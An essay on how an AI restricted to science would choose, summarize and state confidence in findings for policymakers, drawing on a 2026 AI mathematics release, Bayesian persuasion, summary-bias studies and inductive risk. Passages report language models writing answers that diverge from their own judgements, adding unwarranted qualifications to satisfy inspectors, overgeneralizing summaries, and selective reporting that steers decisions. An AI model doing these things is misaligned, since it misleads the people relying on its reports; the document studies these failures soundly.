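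AlphaFold and GNoME each answered one kind of question many times. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were more varied, covering 372 open problems from algebra to theoretical physics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. They found that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, whereas Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three for a sign error and revised fourteen.

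Nobody could read all 722 manuscripts, some of which run to 170–200 pages (Xie, *What the Machine Invented*, 2026). A science minister who gave each one her usual twenty minutes would need about 240 hours. Specialists also struggled. Henry Wilton, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

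Readers sorted the release for themselves, each in a different way. The group theorist Xiaolei Wu told Proofs and Prompts about opening the group theory section first and finding almost all the major open problems in the field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed the results he expected to follow most closely, one of which answered a question he and a colleague had posed in 2007. Xie chose 38 of the 372 problem families for their prominence and had an AI read each one for new methods that mathematicians could use elsewhere. Leech and colleagues graded the main results on criteria including significance, originality and practicality.

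Software can do part of this work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents a system that tries to discard invalid proofs while keeping nearly all the valid ones for experts to review. One part suggests possible errors and another checks whether they are real. Sorting results by correctness in this way needs no information about the audience, but it doesn't rank the correct proofs for the experts.

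The results have already found some use. Xie describes using a lemma from one manuscript, about simple three-layer circuits, to prove a new result for circuits of any fixed depth. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to fund workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results. But all these readers are mathematicians or computer scientists. Three days after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results.

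The released results came from OpenAI's internal frontier model rather than a science-only AI, but access to human writing had not made the model's own writing easy to follow. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the problems it solved, and he quotes her as saying that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

Carter also worries about the volume of findings, and wants separate systems that explain them so that people can decide which to pursue. Mathematicians improvised something similar within days of the October release. They could do so because mathematics already had thousands of people who knew which of those problems mattered to them. A ministry that received 722 findings about rivers would have only a handful of hydrologists to sort through them.

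### Ranking by scientific merit

Perhaps an AI should rank results by scientific merit, as journals and prize committees do, rather than by the minister's needs. It might be able to do this without knowing what anyone plans to do with the results, although the most significant ones may have no practical use. After the October release, experts quickly agreed on some of the highlights. One manuscript proved that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed, cannot lie in a certain region. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that if a human had done it, it would be "an instant Fields Medal". (A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it in November.) Leech and colleagues described the October result's significance as unprecedented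 if true and its practicality as "none".

Ranking by merit is still defensible despite that gap, because merit may predict eventual usefulness better than any current list of decisions. Aaronson argues that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 papers, some of their resulting work would have practical value. The history of number theory offers some support. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for it, but armies now rely on it for encryption. A ranking based on the value of information for the decisions people faced in 1940 would have put number theory last.

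The more basic difficulty is that merit may depend on the audience. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that it does. There are endlessly many truths that nobody has reason to seek, such as the exact distance between every pair of pebbles in a river, so science has to aim at significant truth. Kitcher compares theories to maps. An underground railway map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, but no map is best for every purpose, because mapmakers choose what to include according to what people want to do.

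On Kitcher's account, a question becomes significant through its links to other questions that people already care about, for practical reasons or out of curiosity. A technical problem about the chemistry of clay might matter because it bears on why embankments slump, which matters because people live below them. An opponent could answer that some truths matter because of their place in nature, with the fundamental laws first and other findings mattering to the extent that they help to derive or explain the rest. Kitcher replies that the sciences do not fit into a single hierarchy, and that wanting deep explanations is itself a human interest.

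Kitcher is right about the minister's case, since nothing in the physics of the valley makes the stretch above the town more important than an equally weak stretch above an empty field. His argument is weaker in mathematics, where there is at least a candidate for a purely internal measure of importance. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests judging proofs partly by their size, measured against a shared library of definitions and theorems. A good new concept makes many proofs shorter. Letovsky also discusses *Compression is all you need* (2026), in which Aksenov and colleagues argue that interesting theorems are very rare among all possible theorems and stand out because they shorten the search for others. A science-only AI could calculate a measure of this kind without modelling mathematicians.

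But people built the shared library, and Letovsky says that accidents of history have shaped it. An AI that started from a different library would rank theorems differently. It could perhaps remove the human influence by building its own library from scratch, but its ranking might then favour concepts that no living mathematician uses. Wilton similarly writes that the value of the problems themselves is "the value we have given them". Leech and colleagues count 90 of the October results among the 500 open problems that AIs regard as most important, but those AIs had learned about mathematics from people.

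Even if compression does measure merit, it ranks results by their value to further science. It would rank a general formula for how gravel builds up on river beds far above the single number "1 in 40". A hydrologist might agree with that order, but the minister needs the number before the next wet winter.

### Steering with true results

Somebody has to choose results with a use in mind, and whoever does gains some power over the decision, even without lying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge to show how much a person can influence someone else's decision with only true information.

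A judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. She chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and by law she must report the outcome truthfully. The judge knows exactly which tests and witnesses she chose.

If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge's estimate that a defendant is guilty stays at 30%, and he acquits everyone. If she orders a perfect investigation, he convicts all the guilty and nobody else, which is 30% of defendants. She gets the most convictions from a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, a rate of 3/7, and it clears the other 40. Half of the 60 defendants it points to are guilty, so the judge's estimate for them rises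 to exactly 50%, which is just enough for him to convict. He convicts all 60 even though he knows that 70 of the 100 are innocent, and he has made no mistake in his reasoning.

She cannot exceed 60%, because the judge's estimates must average to his original 30%. If a fraction *q* of the cases reach the 50% threshold, *q* × 0.5 can be at most 0.3. In general, when the prior probability is below the threshold, the largest share of cases in which a persuader can succeed is the prior divided by the threshold.

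The same arithmetic applies to the town downstream. The prior chance of a flood is 10%. Defences cost 20 and a flood would cause losses of 100, so the town builds once the chance reaches 20%. A construction lobby that chose which analysis to run could get the town to build half the time (0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5) while reporting only correct numbers. Result B would lead the town to build a quarter of the time. The lobby's analysis would be worthless to the town, because the town's expected cost would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10, the same as with no analysis.

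To steer like this, the lobby needs a goal and the town's threshold. A science-only AI that has never seen the costs of building doesn't know the threshold, which is an argument for keeping those costs from it. But the table of costs and losses that lets the AI pick useful results also gives it the threshold. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry therefore applies once the AI has the decision problem, even if it has no information about psychology. If officials select the results instead, the AI can remain ignorant of the costs, but the officials know the threshold and may have goals of their own.

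Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows what kind of investigation the prosecutor ran, but readers of scientific results often don't know what kind of investigation produced them, which makes these readers easier to steer. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A research council that saw only the ten solutions could not tell whether the model solved most such problems or very few. In October OpenAI reported that it had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of around 9%. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, and Wilton complained that OpenAI had not explained how it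 chose them.

Mathematicians have asked for more disclosure of this kind. *A Modest Proposal* reports that an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI consulted before the October release, has called for companies to give details of how they obtained their results. Medicine has gone further by having researchers register clinical trials before they start, so that others can see which trials never reported results. A ministry could use a similar procedure for its flood model. Officials would fix the rule for selecting findings in advance, the AI would log everything it computed, and an auditor with the log and the table of costs could repeat the selection and look for differences. The auditor would not need to understand the minister but would have to be able to read the whole file, so the audit would still require a hydrologist.

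### Results that could do harm

Free information never makes a single rational decision maker worse off, but a published result also reaches other people. A recipe for a poison, for example, may be highly valuable to the people who should not have it. The AI or its operators therefore have to consider who will use a result before deciding whether to release it. Ranking a harmful result low does not help, because it would still be in the released file.

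By 2011, two research teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, had altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following March, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board supported publishing both papers in full, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Its members had the same scientific evidence, but they also had to judge whether public health laboratories would use the mutations to spot dangerous strains early, and whether anyone would use them to start an outbreak.

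An AI might avoid this kind of forecast by following a fixed list. It could withhold any result about certain viruses, or any molecule above a certain toxicity, which it could check using chemistry alone. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues changed a drug-design program to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The program already had the toxicity scores that a filter would need, because drug designers use them to reject bad candidates.

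A list of results to withhold relies on its authors' forecast, at the time of writing, of what people would do. It works best for dangers they already knew about. It also withholds too much, since many cancer drugs and pesticides are highly toxic and their makers have good reasons to study them. Whether a particular toxic molecule is safe to publish depends on how easily someone could make it, which is a question of chemistry and supply, and on whether anyone would want to. LawZero's predictor could estimate the second factor, but a science-only AI could not.

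The AlphaFold database comes closest to a policy of releasing everything. Yet before expanding it to 200 million structures, DeepMind consulted more than thirty outside experts in fields including biology, security and ethics about the risks. They could consider the database as a whole because one protein structure is much like another. With the October release, or a file of findings about everything in a valley, someone would have to consider each result separately and understand it well enough to guess what a stranger could do with it.

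## Summarizing: what may be left out, and for whom

Someone must then shorten the results chosen for the minister. The finding about the drain might fill forty pages with soil pressures and pipe diameters, but she will read only half a page. Statisticians have known since the 1920s how to shorten data without losing anything relevant, but their method doesn't take the reader into account.

### Sufficient for what?

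Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to find out how biased it is, and gets seven heads. The number of heads is what the statistician Ronald Fisher called a sufficient statistic for the bias. Seven heads and three tails can come up in 120 different orders, and all 120 are equally likely whatever the bias is. Anyone who knows the total therefore learns nothing more about the bias from the order. In general, a summary *T* of the data *x* is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if

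P(x | T(x), θ) = P(x | T(x))

By Blackwell's theorem, such a summary is as useful as the full data to every decision maker whose losses depend only on θ and their own actions. So a science-only AI could apparently give everyone the same summary of its results.

Someone still has to choose θ, and if the coin might have worn down during the tosses, their order matters. Short sufficient statistics are also rare. Hydrologists often fit a formula called the generalized extreme value distribution to a river's yearly peaks, and for its parameters no sufficient statistic is much shorter than the list of peaks itself. If a summary had to be sufficient in Fisher's sense, the minister would still be given most of the file.

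A decision-sufficient summary can be much shorter. It leads to the same best action as the full result would, for a stated decision problem:

argminₐ E[c(a,w) | s(x)] = argminₐ E[c(a,w) | x]

Here *s(x)* is the summary, *c(a,w)* is the cost of action *a* if the state of the world is *w*, and argmin picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Someone betting at even odds on the next coin toss, who had no reason to expect a bias either way, needs to know only that the earlier tosses gave more heads than tails.

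The shortest decision-sufficient summary is the recommended action. If the advice "raise the embankment" is given only when that is the best choice given the full file, someone who sees only the advice can choose as well as someone who has read the file. But the advice becomes useless if the price of concrete doubles or an engineer suggests dredging instead, and the minister cannot tell from it how certain the finding is. A practical summary has to cover a range of decisions, which someone must specify.

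### One drug, two buyers

Suppose a science-only AI finds that a drug reduces the yearly risk of a heart attack from 2.0% to 1.5% in people over 65, who make up 30% of the patients. The other 70% have a 1.0% risk with or without the drug. Across all patients, the risk falls from 1.3% to 1.15%.

One buyer is a health service whose rules forbid it to ration by age, so it must treat everyone or no one. The other is an insurer that can choose whom to treat. The drug costs £100 per patient per year.

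| Per 1,000 patients | Treat everyone | Treat only the 300 over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the drug | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| Heart attacks prevented | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost per heart attack prevented | £66,667 | £20,000 |

The health service needs only the average, because the age groups don't change its decision. If it would pay up to £50,000 to prevent a heart attack, it should refuse the drug, and if it would pay £80,000, it should buy it.

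The same average would mislead the insurer. If the insurer valued preventing a heart attack at £50,000 and saw only the average, it would turn down the drug, although treating the over-65s would cost £30,000 and prevent £75,000 worth of heart attacks. At £80,000, it would treat everyone and spend £70,000 on 700 people who get no benefit. The average is accurate in both cases, but it is decision-sufficient only for the other buyer, and the trial data don't show which buyer will read it.

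A summary that gave the results for both age groups and their sizes would serve both buyers, since the health service could calculate the average from them. But a third buyer might be able to select patients by sex, and a fourth by kidney function. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide the patients into 1,024 groups, and a summary that served every possible buyer would have to reproduce the whole file. To write a short summary, the AI needs a list of the characteristics the buyer can act on. The buyer can write this list because it is part of the decision problem.

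### What machine summaries get wrong

*Know Your Audience* (2024) reports that 14 of 120 passages by GPT-3 contained incorrect information. Newer models make fewer such errors, but deciding what to leave out remains difficult. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models' answers with experts' answers to questions about papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 answers each, but they omitted information in 67 and 68 of them, respectively, and the models tended to leave out the same things.

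Summaries often wrongly drop the limits on a finding. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. One trial had found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the 26 weeks.

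Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions. The table shows how many summaries of the abstracts had broad conclusions after a simple request and after one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
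| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The other four models received only the simple request. LLaMA 2 70B produced 51 broad conclusions, ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 and Claude 2 19. Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with the experts who summarize new papers for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher for the models than for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

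These counts don't show how many summaries would have misled anyone. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, and they note that readers often want to know what a result means for them now. A doctor deciding whether to keep a fourteen-year-old on dulaglutide for five years needs to know that the trial lasted 26 weeks, but a wholesaler deciding whether to stock the drug probably doesn't.

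The newest models in that test date from early 2025. Two studies of later models, on related tasks, found errors in opposite directions. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted conference papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly answered no for 98% of the questions. In its ordinary answers it stated this plainly for only 8%, and mostly described much of the work as already done in earlier papers. Of 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, 34 were wrong, yet the models rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps between what they judged to be true and what they wrote.

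*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also be too cautious. The researchers asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added about 1.3 qualifications unsupported by the source per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals and 0.08 for Claude Opus 5.5. The models added almost none when asked only to polish the text, and the most when told to address a reviewer's likely concerns.

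Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers and agreed that most of its outright retractions were warranted. But they also agreed that 36 of the 60 qualifications added by three models gave a careful reader no new information. AI reviewers gave lower scores when another model removed only the qualifications. Four human readers, however, found GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified versions harder to read than its polished ones. These heavily qualified paragraphs are a mild example of what Kumar and Garrabrant worried about, which is work shaped to satisfy its inspectors.

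### How people read "the drug helps"

A summary can keep the right facts and still mislead through its wording. "The drug helps older patients" is a generic, a sentence about a category that doesn't say how many of its members it covers. It could mean some, most or all older patients.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might", and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale. Psychologists rated generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 0.53 higher. The ratings of a small group of experts from other fields did not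 differ from laypeople's. A minister who trained as a lawyer would probably belong with these experts, so a medical researcher who writes "the drug helps" may mean something narrower than the minister understands.

Participants also chose the best wording for a moderately strong finding. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often with the explanation that non-experts would find it easier to use. That assumption was wrong for the laypeople in the study, who mostly preferred the more careful sentence.

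The differences in ratings are modest, and nobody in the study had to make a decision. As with the clay samples, giving numbers would avoid most of the problem. "Among people over 65, 15 in 1,000 had a heart attack with the drug and 20 in 1,000 without it" leaves much less open to interpretation than "helps".

### Writing for a typical reader

Perhaps one format could serve most policymakers. The journal *Nature Energy* introduced a policy brief with a title, a short statement of the problem, about 150 words of findings, about 100 words on methods, and four to six recommendations or other implications. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) collected 85 papers whose authors had also written such a brief. It had thirteen models write briefs from the papers and used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score them against the authors' own.

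For complete briefs, Grok-3-beta scored highest, with about 90 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 84. GPT-4o scored 69, and LLaMA 3.1 8B scored lowest, with 59. Two people who did the same task for three papers scored 93 and 95. The other models tested were DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, two more versions of LLaMA, two of Gemma and two of Qwen3.

The weaker briefs failed in ways that would matter to a minister. One paper compared national plans for removing carbon dioxide from the air with what climate targets require. Its authors' brief gave the planned increase as 0.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050, but GPT-4o omitted both figures. Qwen3-8B recommended public ownership and progressive income taxes in a brief on a paper that had recommended neither. Where researchers advised governments to concentrate on ending subsidies for the most damaging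 fuels, especially coal, Gemma-3-12B instead suggested building public support through clear communication.

The format sets a brief's length, order and level of detail in advance. It includes a space for implications but doesn't specify whose decision they concern, so a brief on the heart drug could follow every rule and still give the insurer only the average. The scores measure how closely a brief matches what the researchers wrote, and no policymaker used the briefs to make a decision.

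*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) tested GPT-4's summaries on readers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors for a short statement of why their work matters, and Markowitz had GPT-4 write such statements from 800 abstracts. The prompt told GPT-4 to write for a scientist from outside the field with an undergraduate education, and to avoid numbers and measurements unless necessary. The words in GPT-4's statements were more common than those in the authors' own. In an experiment with 250 people, those who read GPT-4's versions described the research more accurately in their own words, according to two language models that graded their answers, but did not do significantly better on a multiple-choice question.

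This is evidence that simpler text helps people understand what they read, but the graders did not test whether anyone could act on it. A summary of the heart drug trial without numbers might be "A new drug lowers the risk of heart attack, especially in older people". Almost anyone could repeat that accurately, but neither buyer could use it to decide. The prompt's advice about numbers may suit a curious scientist, but following it leaves out the numbers a buyer needs.

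### Short on top, full below

An AI could publish its results in layers instead of choosing which readers to write for. The average effect of the drug would go at the top, the effect in each age group beneath it, and the full data at the bottom. Each buyer could read as far as they needed to, and nobody would have to know who they were. Scientific papers already work roughly like this, with an abstract, a main text and supplementary files.

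Layers help a lot when readers know what they are looking for. But the insurer has no reason to open the second layer if the top one gives only an average, so the top layer would have to mention that the effect depends on age. An AI could do this without any information about buyers, for example by following a rule to always name the characteristic that makes the most difference to the effect. That rule would work here, but it would fail if the effect varied even more with a gene that no clinic tests for, because the top layer would then name the gene instead of age.

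The lower layers can also mislead. A 1988 trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks found that aspirin saved lives. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared slightly harmful for those born under Gemini or Libra. They included this result to show how easily chance produces differences between small groups. A buyer who searches 1,024 groups of patients will find many such differences, and some will look more plausible than a difference between star signs.

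Many readers will read only the summary. Markowitz's first experiment, with 274 people and five pairs of texts, found that readers rated a summary's author as more trustworthy and credible when the summary was simpler. The second, with twenty pairs, found no statistically significant difference on either measure. The paper's abstract reports the first result but not the second. SciCommBites' *Can AI Make Science More Trustworthy?*, a digest by a human writer and two editors, does the same. Its one-sentence summary states that AI-generated summaries make scientists seem more trustworthy and credible. The full paper is free to read, but someone who read only the digest would have no reason to look for the missing result.

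Someone therefore has to decide what goes in the top layer. Researchers usually write their own abstracts, and they often overstate their findings. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts evaluating AI systems generalize from the particular models tested to AI as a whole. A machine that relies on abstracts can repeat the overstatement. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section, at least in some fields. Editors could set rules, but according to *ReLay* (2026), only 5.1% of leading health journals give written instructions for plain-language summaries. Governments can also take part, as they do when they approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line.

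A fixed template can prevent some errors. Zyskind used one to build answers automatically from each model's separate yes-or-no judgement and its checks of the cited papers, putting the judgement first. This raised the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that plainly stated a question was open from 8% to 95%. Just asking models to begin with their judgement helped much less, because they then made it less clear in the rest of the answer. The template needed no information about individual readers, but Zyskind already knew what they wanted to find out.

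The readers could also supply that information themselves. On a page about the heart drug, the buyer could first enter whether it can select patients by age and how much it would pay to prevent a heart attack. The AI behind the page would then calculate the summary using only those answers and the trial data. This would work for age, sex and kidney function, because doctors have long sorted patients by them and the page's designers would know to ask. It would fail for anything the designers had not thought to ask about, such as the drain under the embankment.

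## Reporting how certain a result is

Whoever summarizes a result also has to tell the reader how sure to be of it. Suppose the AI finds signs that the disused drain is washing soil out from under the embankment, and it puts the probability that this is happening between 64% and 68%. The ministry's form has room for one phrase from the likelihood scale that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses. On that scale, "about as likely as not" covers 33–66% and "likely" covers 66–100%. The AI's estimate falls partly in each range, so whoever fills in the form has to choose between the two phrases. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can make choices like this on scientific grounds alone.

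### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one because the evidence is incomplete. Rudner (1953) built a four-step argument on this risk in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
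4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science, and not only as citizens. In his example, anyone would want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction before they would set it off.

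A little arithmetic shows where the threshold comes from. If *p* is the probability that a hypothesis is true, *a* is the cost of accepting it when it is false, and *r* is the cost of rejecting it when it is true, then accepting it costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average and rejecting it costs *p* × *r*. Accepting is the cheaper choice when

p > a / (a + r)

If selling a lethal batch of the drug is 999 times as bad as destroying a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%. If selling a faulty batch of buckles is only three times as bad as scrapping a good one, the threshold is 75%.

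The two errors often harm different people. The people living below the embankment risk being flooded if the ministry wrongly accepts that the drain is harmless, while taxpayers pay for an unnecessary repair if it wrongly rejects the claim. Raising the threshold moves risk from the residents to the taxpayers, and the formula doesn't determine how to weigh a flooded house against a higher tax bill.

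Many scientists avoid thinking about this by using a customary threshold, such as the 5% significance level, which limits how often a test shows an effect where there is none. There is "nothing sacred" about such levels, according to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes. Scientists who follow the custom apply the same tolerance for error to drugs as to buckles.

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the argument around 2000 and applied it to earlier stages of research. Her main example is the study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Scientists had to interpret ambiguous data and choose between a model with a safe dose and one in which even tiny doses do some harm. Underestimating the risk would expose the public to a poison, while overestimating it would shut down useful industries. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas (2007) argues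 that values can help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it.

If the argument is sound, a science-only AI that simply states "the drain is washing out soil" relies on a threshold of certainty. Either someone set that threshold with human losses in mind, or nobody chose it deliberately.

### Accepting nothing

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let somebody else decide what to do about it, rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves.

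He uses the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor wants to know whether to inject a child with it, and a vet wants to know whether to inject a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will give one of them the wrong answer. Always using the strictest threshold doesn't solve this, because the vet would then withhold a vaccine that is safe enough for the monkey. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against their own stakes. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, because they bear on countless decisions and a mistake would have different consequences in each.

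Jeffrey's scientist is close to what LawZero wants from its predictor, and the idea also suits a science-only AI. If a leaking drain would cause £20 million of damage, a 66% chance of a leak means an expected loss of £13.2 million, which officials can compare with the price of a repair. If the possible values between 0.64 and 0.68 average 0.66, the expected loss is the same as if the AI had reported exactly 0.66, so officials don't need the range unless they could wait for better measurements. In that case, the width of the range affects what those measurements are worth.

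Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.66 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.66, and so has to judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

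Jeffrey seems right that having a credence doesn't require accepting anything about it, just as a thermometer can stand at 20 degrees without a hypothesis about temperature. But somebody who has to rely on the credence needs to know whether it is reliable. The ministry could check whether the AI is calibrated, which would mean that about 66% of the claims to which it gives a probability of 66% turn out to be true. With only 100 such claims, chance alone would often move the observed share by up to nine points in either direction. To tell 64% from 68%, officials would need to estimate the share to within two points, which would take more than 2,000 claims. At some point the ministry, not the AI, has to make a judgement of Rudner's kind and decide that the record is good enough. Officials should ask for a longer record when the decision puts a town at risk.

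Philosophers disagree about how much of Jeffrey's position still holds. Hatchwell defends it in *Individual values and inductive risk* using more recent theories of rational belief, while Elliott concludes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* that the traditional ideal of science free from value judgements is very hard to maintain. *Inductive risk* (2022) discusses a more modest version of this ideal, on which scientists should avoid significant value judgements as much as possible. A few small, unavoidable judgements would not defeat that version.

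### Choosing between two phrases

Jeffrey's reply works only if the probability reaches the person who decides. Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, points out that advisers often have to convert what they believe into a coarser form. An adviser who must report either "medium" or "high" confidence, when neither fits exactly, has to guess what policy each report would lead to and how that policy would turn out if the claim were true or false. Steele also distinguishes private decisions from public ones. Publishing a credence is an act with consequences, even though people may not choose the credences they hold.

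In the drain example, an unrepaired leak will cause £20 million of damage, and digging out the drain prevents it. The minister should dig if the chance of a leak is greater than the cost of digging divided by £20 million. We assume she takes each phrase to mean the middle of its band, which is about 50% for "about as likely as not" and 83% for "likely".

| Cost of digging | Dig if the chance is above | Told "66%" | Told "about as likely as not" | Told "likely" |
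|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 10% | Dig | Dig | Dig |
| £11 million | 55% | Dig | Leave | Dig |
| £15 million | 75% | Leave | Leave | Dig |
| £19 million | 95% | Leave | Leave | Leave |

When digging is very cheap or very expensive, both phrases lead her to the same decision. If digging costs £11 million, "about as likely as not" leads her to leave the drain alone, which costs £2.2 million more on average than digging. If it costs £15 million, "likely" leads her to dig, which costs £1.8 million more on average than leaving it. So the better phrase depends on a contractor's price, which has nothing to do with the soil. An adviser who thinks the two prices equally probable should lean slightly towards "likely".

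Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, object to choosing words by their consequences for policy. A minister can't responsibly ignore scientists, so if their moral views shape what they tell her about the facts, those views influence her decision even if she doesn't want them to. The influence probably wouldn't average out across many advisers, since 81% of American scientists in a survey the paper cites were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 52% of the general public. Telling her about the moral views behind the advice wouldn't help much, because she would have to work out what the scientists would have said without them.

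They suggest that advisers should instead choose the wording they expect to make the minister's credences most accurate. On the usual measures of accuracy, this is the wording that brings her credence closest to the adviser's own. The adviser then needs no view on how bad a flood would be, but does need to know how the minister interprets each phrase. If she takes the middle of each band, "about as likely as not" leaves her 16 points from the adviser's 66% and "likely" leaves her 17 points away, so the weaker phrase is very slightly better. But a pragmatic reader would reason that an adviser who thought the chance was above 90% would have written "very likely". She would take "likely" to mean 66–90% and settle at 78%, only 12 points away, so "likely" would be the better phrase for her. This rule replaces a judgement about values with a model of how the audience interprets words, which is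 hardly an improvement for a science-only AI.

### Hedging until it is safe

Perhaps nobody has to choose between the phrases. Under the IPCC's own rules, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), the boundaries between the bands can be "fuzzy", and a range or a full probability distribution is preferable to any of the phrases when there is enough information to give one. The rules also permit an extra phrase, "more likely than not", for anything above 50%. An adviser could truthfully use that phrase for every value between 0.64 and 0.68, or write "64–68%" on a form with more room.

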